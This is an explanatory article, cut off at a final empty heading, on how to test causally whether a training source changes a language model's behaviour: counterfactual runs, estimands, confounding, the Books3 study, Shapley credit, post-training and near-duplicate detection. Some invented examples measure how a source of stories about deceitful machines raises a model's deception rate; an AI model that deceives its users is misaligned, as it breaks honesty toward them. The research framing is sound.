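# How to test whether a training source changes a model's behaviour

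## What does it mean to say that a training source changed a model's behaviour?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a great many adjustable numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on a very large body of text from many sources. In the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed the sources used to train the first two versions of Meta's Llama models. About two-thirds of the text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, and the rest came from Wikipedia, computer code, scientific papers, question-and-answer sites and two collections of books.

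People often attribute a model's striking behaviour to one part of its training text. They might say that it reasons well because the text included a lot of code, or that it misbehaves in tests because the text included so much discussion of misbehaving AI. These are causal claims, and researchers can test them by experiment. The *source* is the training material whose effect they are testing, and a written rule defines what belongs to it.

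Developers ask such questions when they decide which data to buy, collect or leave out. Safety researchers ask them about text that might make a model more dangerous or less honest. Rights holders want to know how much value their work adds to a model. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) cites a reported price of about $60 million a year for access to Reddit's content, and points out that no well-established framework exists for setting such a price. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) studies how model performance changes when copyright holders bar web crawlers from their pages, and calls the effect the data compliance gap.

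### How training works

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Jia and Nagaraj report that Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. The training program takes the tokens in batches, groups of passages that it processes together. For each batch, it compares the model's predictions with the tokens that come next, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Each of these updates is called a step. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, and developers usually lower it towards the end, so text that arrives late in a run produces smaller updates. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step.

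Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. Midtraining is a later, shorter stage on selected data. Together they produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably act as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, for example through supervised fine-tuning (further training on sample answers) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, chiefly its starting weights and the order of its data. Two runs on the same text with different seeds end with different weights and somewhat different behaviour.

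All training sources change the same weights, so nobody can inspect a finished model and tell what one source, such as Wikipedia or a collection of novels, contributed.

### The comparison behind the claim

A training source changed a model's behaviour if the model behaves differently from the one the same developer would have trained without that source. Usually only one of these two models exists. Statisticians call the two results potential outcomes, because either could have happened. An experiment adds a second training run to produce the missing model, giving a treated run with the source and a control run without it.

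König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, turn this into a definition. They write ψ for the training recipe, meaning every part of training that a developer controls, from the architecture to the data and the seeds. A treatment *a* is a change to the recipe, and *y* is the outcome of interest, such as a test score. The recipe-specific treatment effect is then

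$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[\,y(a) \mid \psi\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,y(\varnothing) \mid \psi\,],$$

that is, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome of the unmodified recipe. Take an invented case. If runs with a collection of programming forums solve 42% of a set of reasoning problems on average, and runs without it solve 38%, the effect of adding the forums is 4 percentage points. Where the forums were in the recipe all along and the experimenter takes them out, the treatment in König and colleagues' notation is the removal and the effect is minus 4. The names "treated run" and "control run" stay with the presence and absence of the source in both cases.

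The effect is specific to one training recipe. A larger model, or one with longer post-training, may show a different effect or none. A study also has to state which runs its expectation averages over. König and colleagues count the seeds as part of the recipe. Taken literally, this means the average covers only variation that nobody controls, such as rounding differences between computers. Yet the ideal experiment in their glossary trains many models with and without the treatment and compares the averages. Most people who make a claim about a source also mean it to hold for other seeds.

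*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) builds the missing model by going back to a checkpoint, editing documents in the batches that followed, and repeating that stretch of training to get a "counterfactual" checkpoint. It defines a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after such an edit. The edited text can have a causal effect without being the only cause of the behaviour, and the behaviour may persist when the text is removed. In the invented case, the forums account for 4 points but not the other 38.

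### Resemblance and self-report

Much of the evidence that people offer in public involves no comparison of this kind. The most familiar sort is output that looks like the source. Even a word-for-word match, however, does not prove that training on the passage produced it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu et al., 2025) collects counterexamples, some of them almost trivial. A model given the start of a list of American presidents with their terms of office continues with the right names and dates, and a model given a web page's heading that breaks off after "Part 1" continues with "Part 2", "Part 3" and so on. A model can learn such sequences from many other texts.

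In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) turned this test into a comparison between models. They gave a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the first 25 tokens of documents from its own training data and noted where it completed the next 25 exactly. Many of these sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. They then removed every verbatim copy of 1,000 such sequences from the data, trained a new model, and tracked how many of the sequences each model could complete. Verbatim training on a sequence cannot explain why the new model still completes it.

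A book can also influence a model that reproduces almost none of its words, so a lack of copied text does not show that the book had no effect. Nobody in the *Kadrey* case disputed that Meta had trained Llama on the plaintiffs' books. Yet Meta's expert, using prompts designed to extract training text, could get no Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from them. The plaintiffs' own expert reached 50 tokens in 60% of tests with the model that reproduced the most text. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Meta had post-trained its models to prevent such output. Similarity scores and influence functions, which estimate how far a training document contributed to an output, are more refined than comparing texts by eye, but neither method involves training the second model.

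Asking the model cannot settle whether a source changed its behaviour, because its answer is one more prediction of likely text. A model trained on news reports about a book collection can name that collection without having been trained on a page of it, and a model may describe its own habits correctly without having any information about why it has them. Even a true answer to "were you trained on this?" would establish only whether the source was present. The causal question also depends on how the model would behave if it had been trained without the source, and the model being questioned has no access to that version.

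### Comparing public models

A more serious approach uses the hundreds of models that developers have already released. If models trained on a certain kind of data do better than models trained without it, the data might be the reason. But this comparison is subject to confounding, in which a third factor influences both which models get the data and how well they do. König and colleagues single out calendar time. Newer models differ from older ones in architecture, data and much else, so anything that became common recently will be associated with higher scores, whether or not it helps.

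Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, put a size on the problem. They took 56 base models and two tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon,$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* the computing power that went into pretraining, *c<sub>e</sub>* the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, *r* the score from guessing, *ε* random noise, and *N* equals 1 for models trained after November 2023. The coefficient θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computing power. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Then the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same question-and-answer data and tested them again, and θ fell to half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish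 from zero.

Their explanation is that newer models had already been trained more on material resembling the tests. To check this, they fine-tuned only the older models on such material. The fine-tuned models outscored the untouched versions by about 9 and 22 points, much like the original gaps. This is the strongest part of the argument because the researchers made the change themselves. If someone had used the scores from before this fine-tuning to study a collection of text that developers began adding in 2024, they could have credited the collection with many of those points even if it had contributed nothing.

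Fine-tuning every model in the same way is a useful but incomplete correction. As König and colleagues observe, it changes the question from what pretraining did to how readily a model adapts to the test. The result also depends on the fine-tuning data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of MMLU, whose accompanying training set is mostly about reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. For many public models, researchers cannot correct for differences in data at all, because the developers have not disclosed what data they used.

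### The best observational case: Books3

Calendar time is less likely to confound a comparison of how a single model treats different pieces of text. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) took a similar approach with existing data in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They drew a causal graph, a diagram of which factors they assumed to influence which, and used it to estimate how much simple statistics of the training text affected the factual answers of 32 models.

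Jia and Nagaraj applied the idea to Books3, a file of about 196,000 pirated books that Shawn Presser packaged for training language models. They write that the ideal experiment would take many comparable books, train a model on some of them, and compare its knowledge of those books with its knowledge of the rest, but this costs far too much at the scale of commercial models. They instead tested six existing models on 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. For each book, they drew about 100 short passages, hid a name in each, and counted how often the model supplied the hidden name.

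Books in Books3 may be better known and more widely quoted than books outside it, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year as an instrumental variable, meaning one that affects a book's chance of inclusion and affects the score only through inclusion. Books3 has many titles from 2011 to 2014 and few from after 2018, so a book from 2018 was much more likely to be included than one from 2022.

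| Model | Estimated effect of inclusion in Books3 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.84 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 2.31 | 0.42 |
| Llama 70B | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 1.10 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 1.04 | 0.49 |
| Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The models gave the right name only 4 to 16% of the time on average, so the gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo is about 23% of its usual score. The trustworthiness of these figures depends on four kinds of validity, which König and colleagues adapt from the social sciences.

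*Statistical validity* means that the estimate is reliable given a finite, noisy sample. With nearly 13,000 books, the estimates for the two GPT models are reliable, but those for Claude and Gemini are only about two standard errors from zero.

The study is weakest on *internal validity*, which means that the estimate reflects a causal effect. Publication year can affect the score in another way, because a book that came out after a developer had finished collecting data could not be in the model in any form. Llama may also well have trained on books that the study counts as untreated, which would shrink the estimated effect. Jia and Nagaraj took the text of all their test books from LibGen, a pirate library, and the court record in *Kadrey* shows that Meta decided in 2023 to train on works from LibGen. The results are consistent across methods for the GPT models but not for Claude or Llama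 8B, although Jia and Nagaraj regard them as consistent overall. A simpler regression, which only compares books from 2011–2020 with all others, gives 2.71 points for Claude instead of 1.04, and 1.08 for Llama 8B instead of almost nothing. The estimated effect is negative for the most popular books, which Jia and Nagaraj find puzzling.

*External validity* means that the effect carries over to the training recipe one cares about. The results differ between the two sizes of Llama, so the figure for one model is a poor predictor of the figure for another.

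*Construct validity* means that the treatment and the outcome, as measured, match the ones in the question. The legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, accepts that Books3 measurably affected recall but objects to calling a score for guessing hidden names "performance", since it has little to do with summarising, reasoning or following instructions. The treatment is also mismatched, because Jia and Nagaraj's study records whether a book appears in a public list, not whether a model was trained on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether they trained on the listed books, so Jia and Nagaraj can only infer this training from the effect they set out to measure.

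## Which effect should the test estimate?

"The effect of the source" can refer to several quantities. An experimenter can remove the source from the full training data or add it to data that lack it, measure the base model or the finished assistant, and report the result of one run or an average over many. These choices can change the answer tenfold, even when every test is done correctly. The exact quantity a test is meant to estimate is its *estimand*, and the experimenter has to state it before computing any estimate.

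The idea is most developed in drug trials. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international council that harmonises technical rules for medicines, sets out the steps in order. Planners first turn the trial's objective into an estimand. They then choose an estimator, the method for calculating a numerical estimate from the trial's data. Further analyses show how much the estimate depends on the estimator's assumptions.

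*The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) reports that the pharmaceutical industry has widely adopted this framework, and lists five components of an estimand. One component is intercurrent events, which are events that happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean, such as a patient taking a second drug. All five components have counterparts in a training experiment.

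| Component | In a drug trial | In a test of a training source |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments | The drug and its alternative | The training data with the source, and the data without it |
| Population | Patients of a stated kind | Runs of a stated recipe, with a rule for what varies between them |
| Endpoint | Blood pressure after twelve weeks | Share of test conversations in which the model lies |
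| Intercurrent events | The patient takes additional medication | The developer post-trains the model |
| Summary measure | Difference in means | Difference in means, in spread, or between whole distributions |

Unlike the patients in a trial, a population of training runs exists only as a description, such as all runs with a given architecture and amount of data, whatever the seed. The description matters because effects differ between training recipes. König and colleagues point to work in which conclusions about the best training data flipped when other training settings changed. A study that pools several recipes estimates their average effect, which may not match the effect for any of them.

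*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), which studies the effect of giving a fragment of text its own token, also separates two estimands. The causal estimand contains a counterfactual, and the statistical estimand restates it in observable quantities. This restatement is easy when an experimenter trains models both with and without the source, because both terms are averages over real runs. The Books3 study had only one version of each model, so Jia and Nagaraj needed assumptions about publication years to get from the causal estimand to the statistical one.

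### Removing a source, adding it, or changing the dose

Because training sources overlap, removing a source can have a different effect from adding it. In an invented example, a forum archive (A) and a story collection (B) both contain many tales of deceitful machines. A model trained on neither deceives its user in 10% of test conversations. The rate is 30% with either source alone and 32% with both.

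Removing the forum archive from the full data lowers the rate from 32% to 30%, an effect of 2 points. Adding it to data with neither source raises the rate from 10% to 30%, an effect of 20 points. A developer deciding whether to drop the archive but keep the stories needs the 2-point figure. That figure would be a poor guide to whether forum text of this kind can make a model deceptive at all, so someone studying that question needs the 20-point figure.

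Neither figure suits a dispute over credit. If the owners of the two collections want to divide responsibility for the joint effect of 22 points, the removal effects account for only 4 of them and the addition effects add up to 40. The Shapley average, a rule from the theory of cooperative games for dividing what a group achieves together, solves this by averaging a source's effect over every order in which the sources could join the data. With *v* for the behaviour rate, the archive's share is

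$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(A,B) - v(B)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 11.$$

The story collection also gets 11, and the shares add up to 22. But no developer who adds or drops the archive would observe a change of 11 points. The share also depends on how people divide the text into sources. Suppose the story collection consists of two halves, that any one of the three parts alone gives 30%, and that any two or more give 32%. Treating the halves as separate sources cuts the archive's share from 11 to about 7.3, although the text is the same. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of sources, and an exact calculation for ten sources needs results for all 1,024.

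Overlap also causes trouble for methods that score documents one at a time. Training data attribution methods trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. As Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, most of these methods score a group by adding up its members' scores. If the scores are removal effects, the two collections together get 4 points, although removing both would change the rate by 22 points.

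Bae and colleagues judge such methods by retraining models on 100 random subsets of the data. A design that draws its training sets at random has its own estimand, an average effect that depends on how often each source is included. The archive's average effect is again 11 points if the story collection is in half of the runs, but it falls to 3.8 if the collection is in 90% of them. The estimand is therefore undefined if a report gives the average without the inclusion rate.

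Many practical decisions are about how much of a source to use. A developer may consider doubling the forum text, or repeating it three times instead of once. The estimand is then the difference in the model's behaviour between two stated doses. The effect of one change in dose may not predict the effect of another well, since adding more similar text can change almost nothing. Influence functions approximate the effect of a very small change in a document's weight, which is a different quantity from the effect of removing the document.

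The treatment also includes the stage of training at which the text is introduced. To save compute, privacy researchers often fine-tune a finished model several times on the same documents instead of pretraining on them once. König and colleagues explain that repetition makes a model leak more, while examples from early in a long pretraining run tend to fade. This repeated fine-tuning therefore estimates the effect of a different treatment and overstates the leakage from pretraining.

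### Compared with what?

A control run can lack the source in more than one way. It can be shorter, or it can contain other text in the source's place, and the choice of that text changes what the difference means. *LeakScale* (2026), which estimates the effect of exposing a model to benchmark material, has an unusually explicit comparison. It divides families of related test items into halves A and B and trains one adapter, a small set of extra weights for an existing model, on each half. For each model and subject area, the estimand is

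$$\text{effect} = \frac{(E_1 - U_1) + (E_2 - U_2) + \dots + (E_n - U_n)}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of families. For each family, *E* is the average accuracy of the adapter whose training data contained that family's material, and *U* is the average accuracy of the other adapter on the same items.

Both adapters have had the same kind of training, so comparing them cancels out any general benefit of fine-tuning. The comparison estimates the effect of training on this family's material instead of other families' material. The effect of fine-tuning compared with leaving the model alone could be much larger or smaller.

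*LeakScale* samples 16 answers per family from each version of the model but treats the family as the unit of uncertainty, because answers about the same material are not independent. It has only two adapters for each model and subject, so the average in the formula covers many families but no seeds beyond those used for these adapters. A claim about what such training usually does would need more adapters.

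### One run, the average run, or all runs

A lawsuit or an incident report usually concerns one model that already exists. The test should then estimate the difference between that model and the one the same run would have produced without the source, with the same starting weights and, as far as possible, the same data order. A developer planning the next model has no particular run to evaluate, so the average effect over seeds is more useful. Bae and colleagues define their target this way, as an expected value over starting weights and batch order.

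A source's average effect across training runs can have the opposite sign from its effect in one particular run. For example, a source that lowers the deception rate on average may have raised it in the run that produced the released model. A single pair of runs, one with the source and one without, also gives weak evidence about the effect of the source's content, because any small edit to the data might have changed the course of training somewhat.

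Averages can also hide a change. Suppose that without a source, every run produces a model that deceives in 20% of test conversations. With the source, half of the runs produce a model that deceives in 5% and the other half in 35%. The mean is the same, but a developer who can do only one run and won't release a model above 30% now has a 50% chance of getting a model it won't release.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore make the whole distribution over runs the target. They treat a training run as one draw from the distribution of models that a dataset can produce, and they define the influence of a training example *z* as

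$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\left(P_{\mathcal{D}} \,\|\, P_{\mathcal{D} \setminus z}\right).$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the distribution of the outcome over runs on the full dataset, $P_{\mathcal{D} \setminus z}$ is the distribution over runs without the example, and Δ is the measure of difference the researcher chooses. The same definition works for a whole source. The invented source has no influence if Δ is the difference in means, but a large influence if Δ is the change in variance, because removing the source reduces the variance from 225 squared points to zero. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results of one set of runs would have to move to match those of the other, is 15 points.

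Such cases occur in small neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks on a simple curve-fitting task and asked which data point most affected the prediction at one chosen input. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, but removing another, which shifted the average only modestly, made the retrained networks disagree with each other far more. In a second experiment, on images of handwritten digits, they predicted which examples to remove to make repeated training runs more alike, and retraining confirmed the prediction. They did not test language models, so it is unknown how often a text source changes the spread of a behaviour without moving its mean.

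Earlier studies found that influence functions poorly predict the result of retraining a model with one example removed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of outcomes, while ordinary variation between runs is large, so even a perfect method's predictions would correlate weakly with the outcome of any one retraining. An experimenter testing a small source with two runs faces the same problem. Estimating the spread or the whole distribution of outcomes is harder still, and is worth the effort mainly when a decision depends on rare or extreme runs.

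### Before or after post-training

An experimenter can measure the outcome just after the model trains on the source's text, at the end of base training, or after post-training. Some effects fade between the first two points. Post-training raises a different problem because it is meant to change behaviour, often the behaviour under study.

In the invented case with two sources, adding the forum archive alone raised the deception rate from 10% to 30%. If these were base models, and the same post-training brought the rates down to 3% and 4%, the effect before post-training would be 20 points, and the total effect, which includes any change post-training makes to the difference, would be 1 point. The total effect matters to the assistant's users, while the earlier effect matters to a developer who releases the base model or worries that later fine-tuning could bring the behaviour back. Base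 models that behave alike could also become assistants that behave differently, if the source changed how the model responds to post-training.

Guidance from the FDA, the U.S. drug regulator, describes strategies for intercurrent events that translate well to this situation. A *treatment policy* strategy uses the final outcome whether or not the patient took additional medication. The equivalent is to post-train every model and compare the assistants, which gives the total effect. A *while-on-treatment* strategy uses the patient's response up to the event, which is equivalent to testing the base models. A *hypothetical* strategy uses the outcome that would have occurred without the event. Researchers usually have to infer that outcome from assumptions when studying patients, but a developer can copy a model and run the scenario, for instance by post-training one copy with safety examples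 and another without them. Researchers in both fields must specify the scenario exactly.

"The same post-training" also needs a definition. It could mean that both arms get the same examples for the same number of steps, or that both follow the same stopping rule. (An arm is all the runs that receive the same version of the training data.) If a developer continues safety training until the deception rate is below 5%, the stopping rule itself will keep the total effect on that rate close to zero. The source's effect would then appear in how much safety training each model needed.

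A related problem arises when an experimenter scores honesty only on the questions that each assistant agrees to answer. If the source changes which questions the assistant refuses, the two scores cover different questions. The FDA warns against the same kind of comparison in patients, because those who experience an event on the drug are often not those who would experience it on the alternative. Comparing the two subsets therefore mixes the drug's effect with differences between the people. One remedy is the *composite* strategy, which makes the event part of the outcome, for example by counting each reply as honest, deceptive or a refusal. Another is to estimate the effect only for questions that the assistant would answer in both arms, and to score both arms on those questions.

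### When the model's behaviour shapes its later data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, what the model learns affects the data it trains on later. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and those answers become the next training data. A source that changes the model's early answers therefore also changes its later training data.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two estimands that are the same for fixed data but can differ when the learner's behaviour affects the data it collects. In *replay*, the experimenter alters the effect of one past training event, then trains the altered learner on the same later data as the original run. In *recollection*, the altered learner collects its own later data. Rege analyses single events, but the distinction also applies to a source. Two base models can be trained by reinforcement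 learning on one shared log of answers, or each can learn from the answers it writes itself. Only the second version gives the source's total effect on the finished assistant.

Replay can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Rege proves this for a two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and shifts towards an option when it is rewarded for choosing it. In his example, the learner starts with a 25% chance of choosing option 1, chooses it, receives a reward, and moves to 50%. Each shift is inversely proportional to the chance the learner had of making that choice, so a reward for an unlikely choice moves the learner further.

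In the limiting case of the proof, both options are always rewarded. Suppose the learning rate in the second round is 1.5, and a slightly stronger first lesson would have raised the learner's chance of choosing option 1 from 50% to 51%. Replay keeps the second choice fixed. If that choice was option 1, the learner was already slightly more likely to make it, so the update is smaller and the final chance of choosing option 1 is about a tenth of a percentage point lower. The final chance falls by about the same amount if the choice was option 2. Measured by replay, the first lesson therefore made option 1 less likely in the end. Under recollection, the learner chooses again and is one percentage point more likely to pick option 1. Its final chance of choosing option 1 is about 95% if it picks that option and 5% if it picks option 2, so on average the final chance rises by about 0.8 points.

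More detailed records are not generally enough to determine the recollection effect. Rege shows that two environments can agree on the probability of every possible log, and on how an altered learner would respond to each log, and still differ in the recollection effect. This is because the records don't show how the environment would react to the altered learner. A researcher can still estimate the effect by reweighting the logged data if the learner affects later data only through its own choices, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original run could have produced everything the altered learner might do.

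The gap also shrinks to the order of the squared learning rate when the learning rate is small and no choice is close to certain or impossible. The second condition is hard for language models to meet, because they give most possible next tokens a probability near zero. Rege's results are proofs about small idealised learners, so they don't establish how large the gap is in the post-training of a real assistant. Until someone measures it, an experimenter who wants the total effect should let each model generate its own reinforcement-learning data.

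### Matching the estimand to the question

The following estimands suit five common questions. Every row also needs a stated recipe and a stated outcome.

| Research question | Comparison | When to measure | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the developer drop this source from the next assistant? | Full data against full data without the source | After post-training, with each arm generating its own reinforcement-learning data | Difference in means over seeds |
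| Can text of this kind produce the behaviour at all? | Data without any overlapping source, against the same data plus the source | End of base training | Difference in means over seeds |
| How much of a joint effect should each data owner get credit for? | Every combination of the owners' sources | On the product whose value they are dividing | Shapley average of the mean effects |
| Did the source change this released model? | The released model against a rerun of its own recipe and seed without the source | At the stage of release | Difference within that one pair |
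| Does the source make a dangerous result more likely in some runs? | Full data against full data without the source | Before each release decision | Difference in the share of runs above a stated limit |

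## What counts as part of the source?

A web domain or file name is a poor definition of a source because the same content usually reaches the model by other routes too. In the invented forum example, other sites mirror the archive's threads, bloggers quote them, and readers translate or summarise them. A developer may have had a language model rewrite some of them as textbook passages, and a chatbot trained on the forum may have written some of the advice pages elsewhere in the data. A control run that leaves out only the archive's own files still trains on all of this other material.

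Ordinary data cleaning can leave parts of a source in the training data. The makers of SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens, cut almost half of the bytes by removing near-identical documents. Yet Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found more than 700,000 sequences that still occur in it at least 1,000 times each. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), deleting a benchmark's exact questions can still leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions, synthetic data and samples from other models.

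### Grades of inclusion

The experimenter therefore needs a written inclusion rule, and how broad it should be depends on the research question. In the table below, each rule except the one about style includes everything in the rows above it.

| Rule | What it adds | Question it suits | How to find the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The publisher's own files or pages | Should the developer keep paying for this data feed? | File names, web addresses |
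| Text | Mirrors, quotations and near-copies anywhere in the data | Can the model recite this work because it trained on it? | Hashing, n-gram overlap, MinHash |
| Information | Paraphrases, translations, summaries, synthetic rewrites | Does the model know or do something because of what the work contains? | Embedding search, then a judge |
| Descent | Outputs of models trained on the source | Did the source influence this model by any route? | Records of which model wrote what |
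| Style | Text of the same manner or subject, whoever wrote it | Does writing of this kind cause the behaviour? | Classifiers, keyword lists |

A developer deciding whether to renew a licence needs to count only the licensed files as the source. Copies on other sites will stay in the training data whatever the developer decides, so they should stay in the control run too. The same control run would mislead a novelist who wants to know whether the model learned a plot from her book, because the model could also learn the plot from reviews and summaries. Defining the source by style gives a different and usually much larger source, because most text in that style does not derive from any one publisher.

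### Finding copies

Hashing is the method that needs the least computation. A hash function turns a text into a short number, and identical texts always get the same number, so a program can find exact duplicates among billions of documents by comparing numbers. Changing a single comma produces a different number. Hashing each paragraph separately catches some quotations. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that the makers of the Dolma collection removed exact duplicates of both whole documents and paragraphs.

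An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and many filters treat two texts as overlapping if they share one. To find test questions in their training data, OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 and Meta used 8-grams for Llama 3. Long n-grams miss lightly edited copies, while short ones match unrelated text. For example, many novels contain the 5-gram "at the end of the". *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., 2026) searched 8.3 TiB of data for shared runs of 40 words, and notes that shorter or paraphrased overlaps may remain.

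A graded measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number of different n-grams in both together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The sentences "the old archive closed its doors in March" and "the old archive closed its gates in March" each have seven two-word sequences. They share five of these and contain nine distinct sequences in total, so *J* is 5/9, or 0.56. With three-word sequences, they share three out of nine, and *J* falls to 0.33.

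Computing the Jaccard similarity for every pair of documents would take far too long, so programs estimate it with MinHash. A hash function gives each n-gram a number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. In the example, each of the nine two-word sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two sentences keep the same number only if that sequence is one of the five they share, so the chance of a match is 5/9, which is the Jaccard similarity. With 200 hash functions, about 111 of the numbers should match, and the estimate of *J* has a standard error of about 0.035. The program can then compare only documents whose lists of numbers partly agree.

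SlimPajama removed documents whose 13-gram similarity was above 0.8. A few edits can get a copy past this filter. A 1,000-word document has 988 sequences of 13 words, and changing one word alters up to 13 of them. Nine widely spaced changes alter 117, which leaves 871 shared sequences out of 1,105 in the two versions combined, a similarity of 0.79. Quotations get past the filter even more easily. If a 3,000-word article reproduces a 300-word passage in full, their similarity is only about 0.10. A better measure for excerpts is containment, the share of the passage's n-grams that occur in the article, which here is 100%.

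### What exact matching leaves behind

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* measured the consequences with a deletion test like Bordt and Pawelczyk's, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters (weights) and 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. When the researchers deleted only exact copies of the 50-token sequences that a model could complete, the retrained models still completed up to 40% of those sequences. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even a 5-gram with one of the sequences, the retrained models completed about 1%.

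Every sequence in a random selection of the survivors had near-duplicates in the training data. Under the strictest filter, more of the survivors were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. In a test of a source, a near-duplicate means that the removal failed, whereas a model that can count in Roman numerals without the source shows that the source was not needed, which is a correct result.

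Shilov and his co-authors worked out how much a near-copy counts compared with an exact copy. In their 2026 experiments, they inserted artificial 100-token passages and altered copies of each into the data used to further train four small models. They measured how well the models' token probabilities separated these passages from similar ones they had left out, and calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same separation.

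| Alteration | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The paraphrases that shared more n-grams with the original contributed more to memorisation, so the models seem to have memorised wording much more than meaning. Near-copies are also common. For 100 SlimPajama sequences that each occur about 1,000 times, Shilov and colleagues estimate an average of 3,000 further copies within an edit distance of 10 (about a tenth of the tokens). They chose sequences with many exact copies, so a typical passage will have far fewer near-copies. Their 2024 study found that almost 30% of duplicated sequences in another collection, The Pile, had at least one near-copy with at most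 four tokens replaced.

### The same content in other words

Paraphrases and translations may share almost no n-grams with the original. Researchers look for them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They usually compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Two texts often score high only because they have the same subject, so a person or another model has to judge whether the closest matches are paraphrases or translations.

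Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough search of this kind in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for semantic duplicates of test problems, meaning training examples from which a model could learn to solve the same problem. One problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In the data for the open model Olmo 3, they found a function that does this with different variable names and a different method.

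Researchers embedded all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data. For each problem, they had a language model check candidates from the most similar 0.1% of examples for semantic duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. The best of the filters that developers had described in their own reports removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicate pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

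Rewording weakens memorisation, but a model can still learn a skill from reworded text. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% with exact copies and to 86–88% with reworded ones. It rose just as much on the half of the puzzles the model had not trained on. In a more realistic test, reworded puzzles made up 5% of the fine-tuning examples, with four versions of each puzzle. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half after this training than after fine-tuning without the puzzles, although part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because fine-tuning without the puzzles lowered its score.

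The pattern did not hold on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Exact copies added 11.5 points on the puzzles the model had trained on, while reworded copies added little or lowered the score. Still, an experimenter studying reasoning cannot assume that deleting near-verbatim copies removes most of the source's influence, even if that is a reasonable approximation for recitation.

When a rule about style defines the source, there may be no original text to compare documents with. The experimenter instead trains a classifier on examples people have labelled as fitting the rule or not, and excludes every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

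### Text that other models wrote

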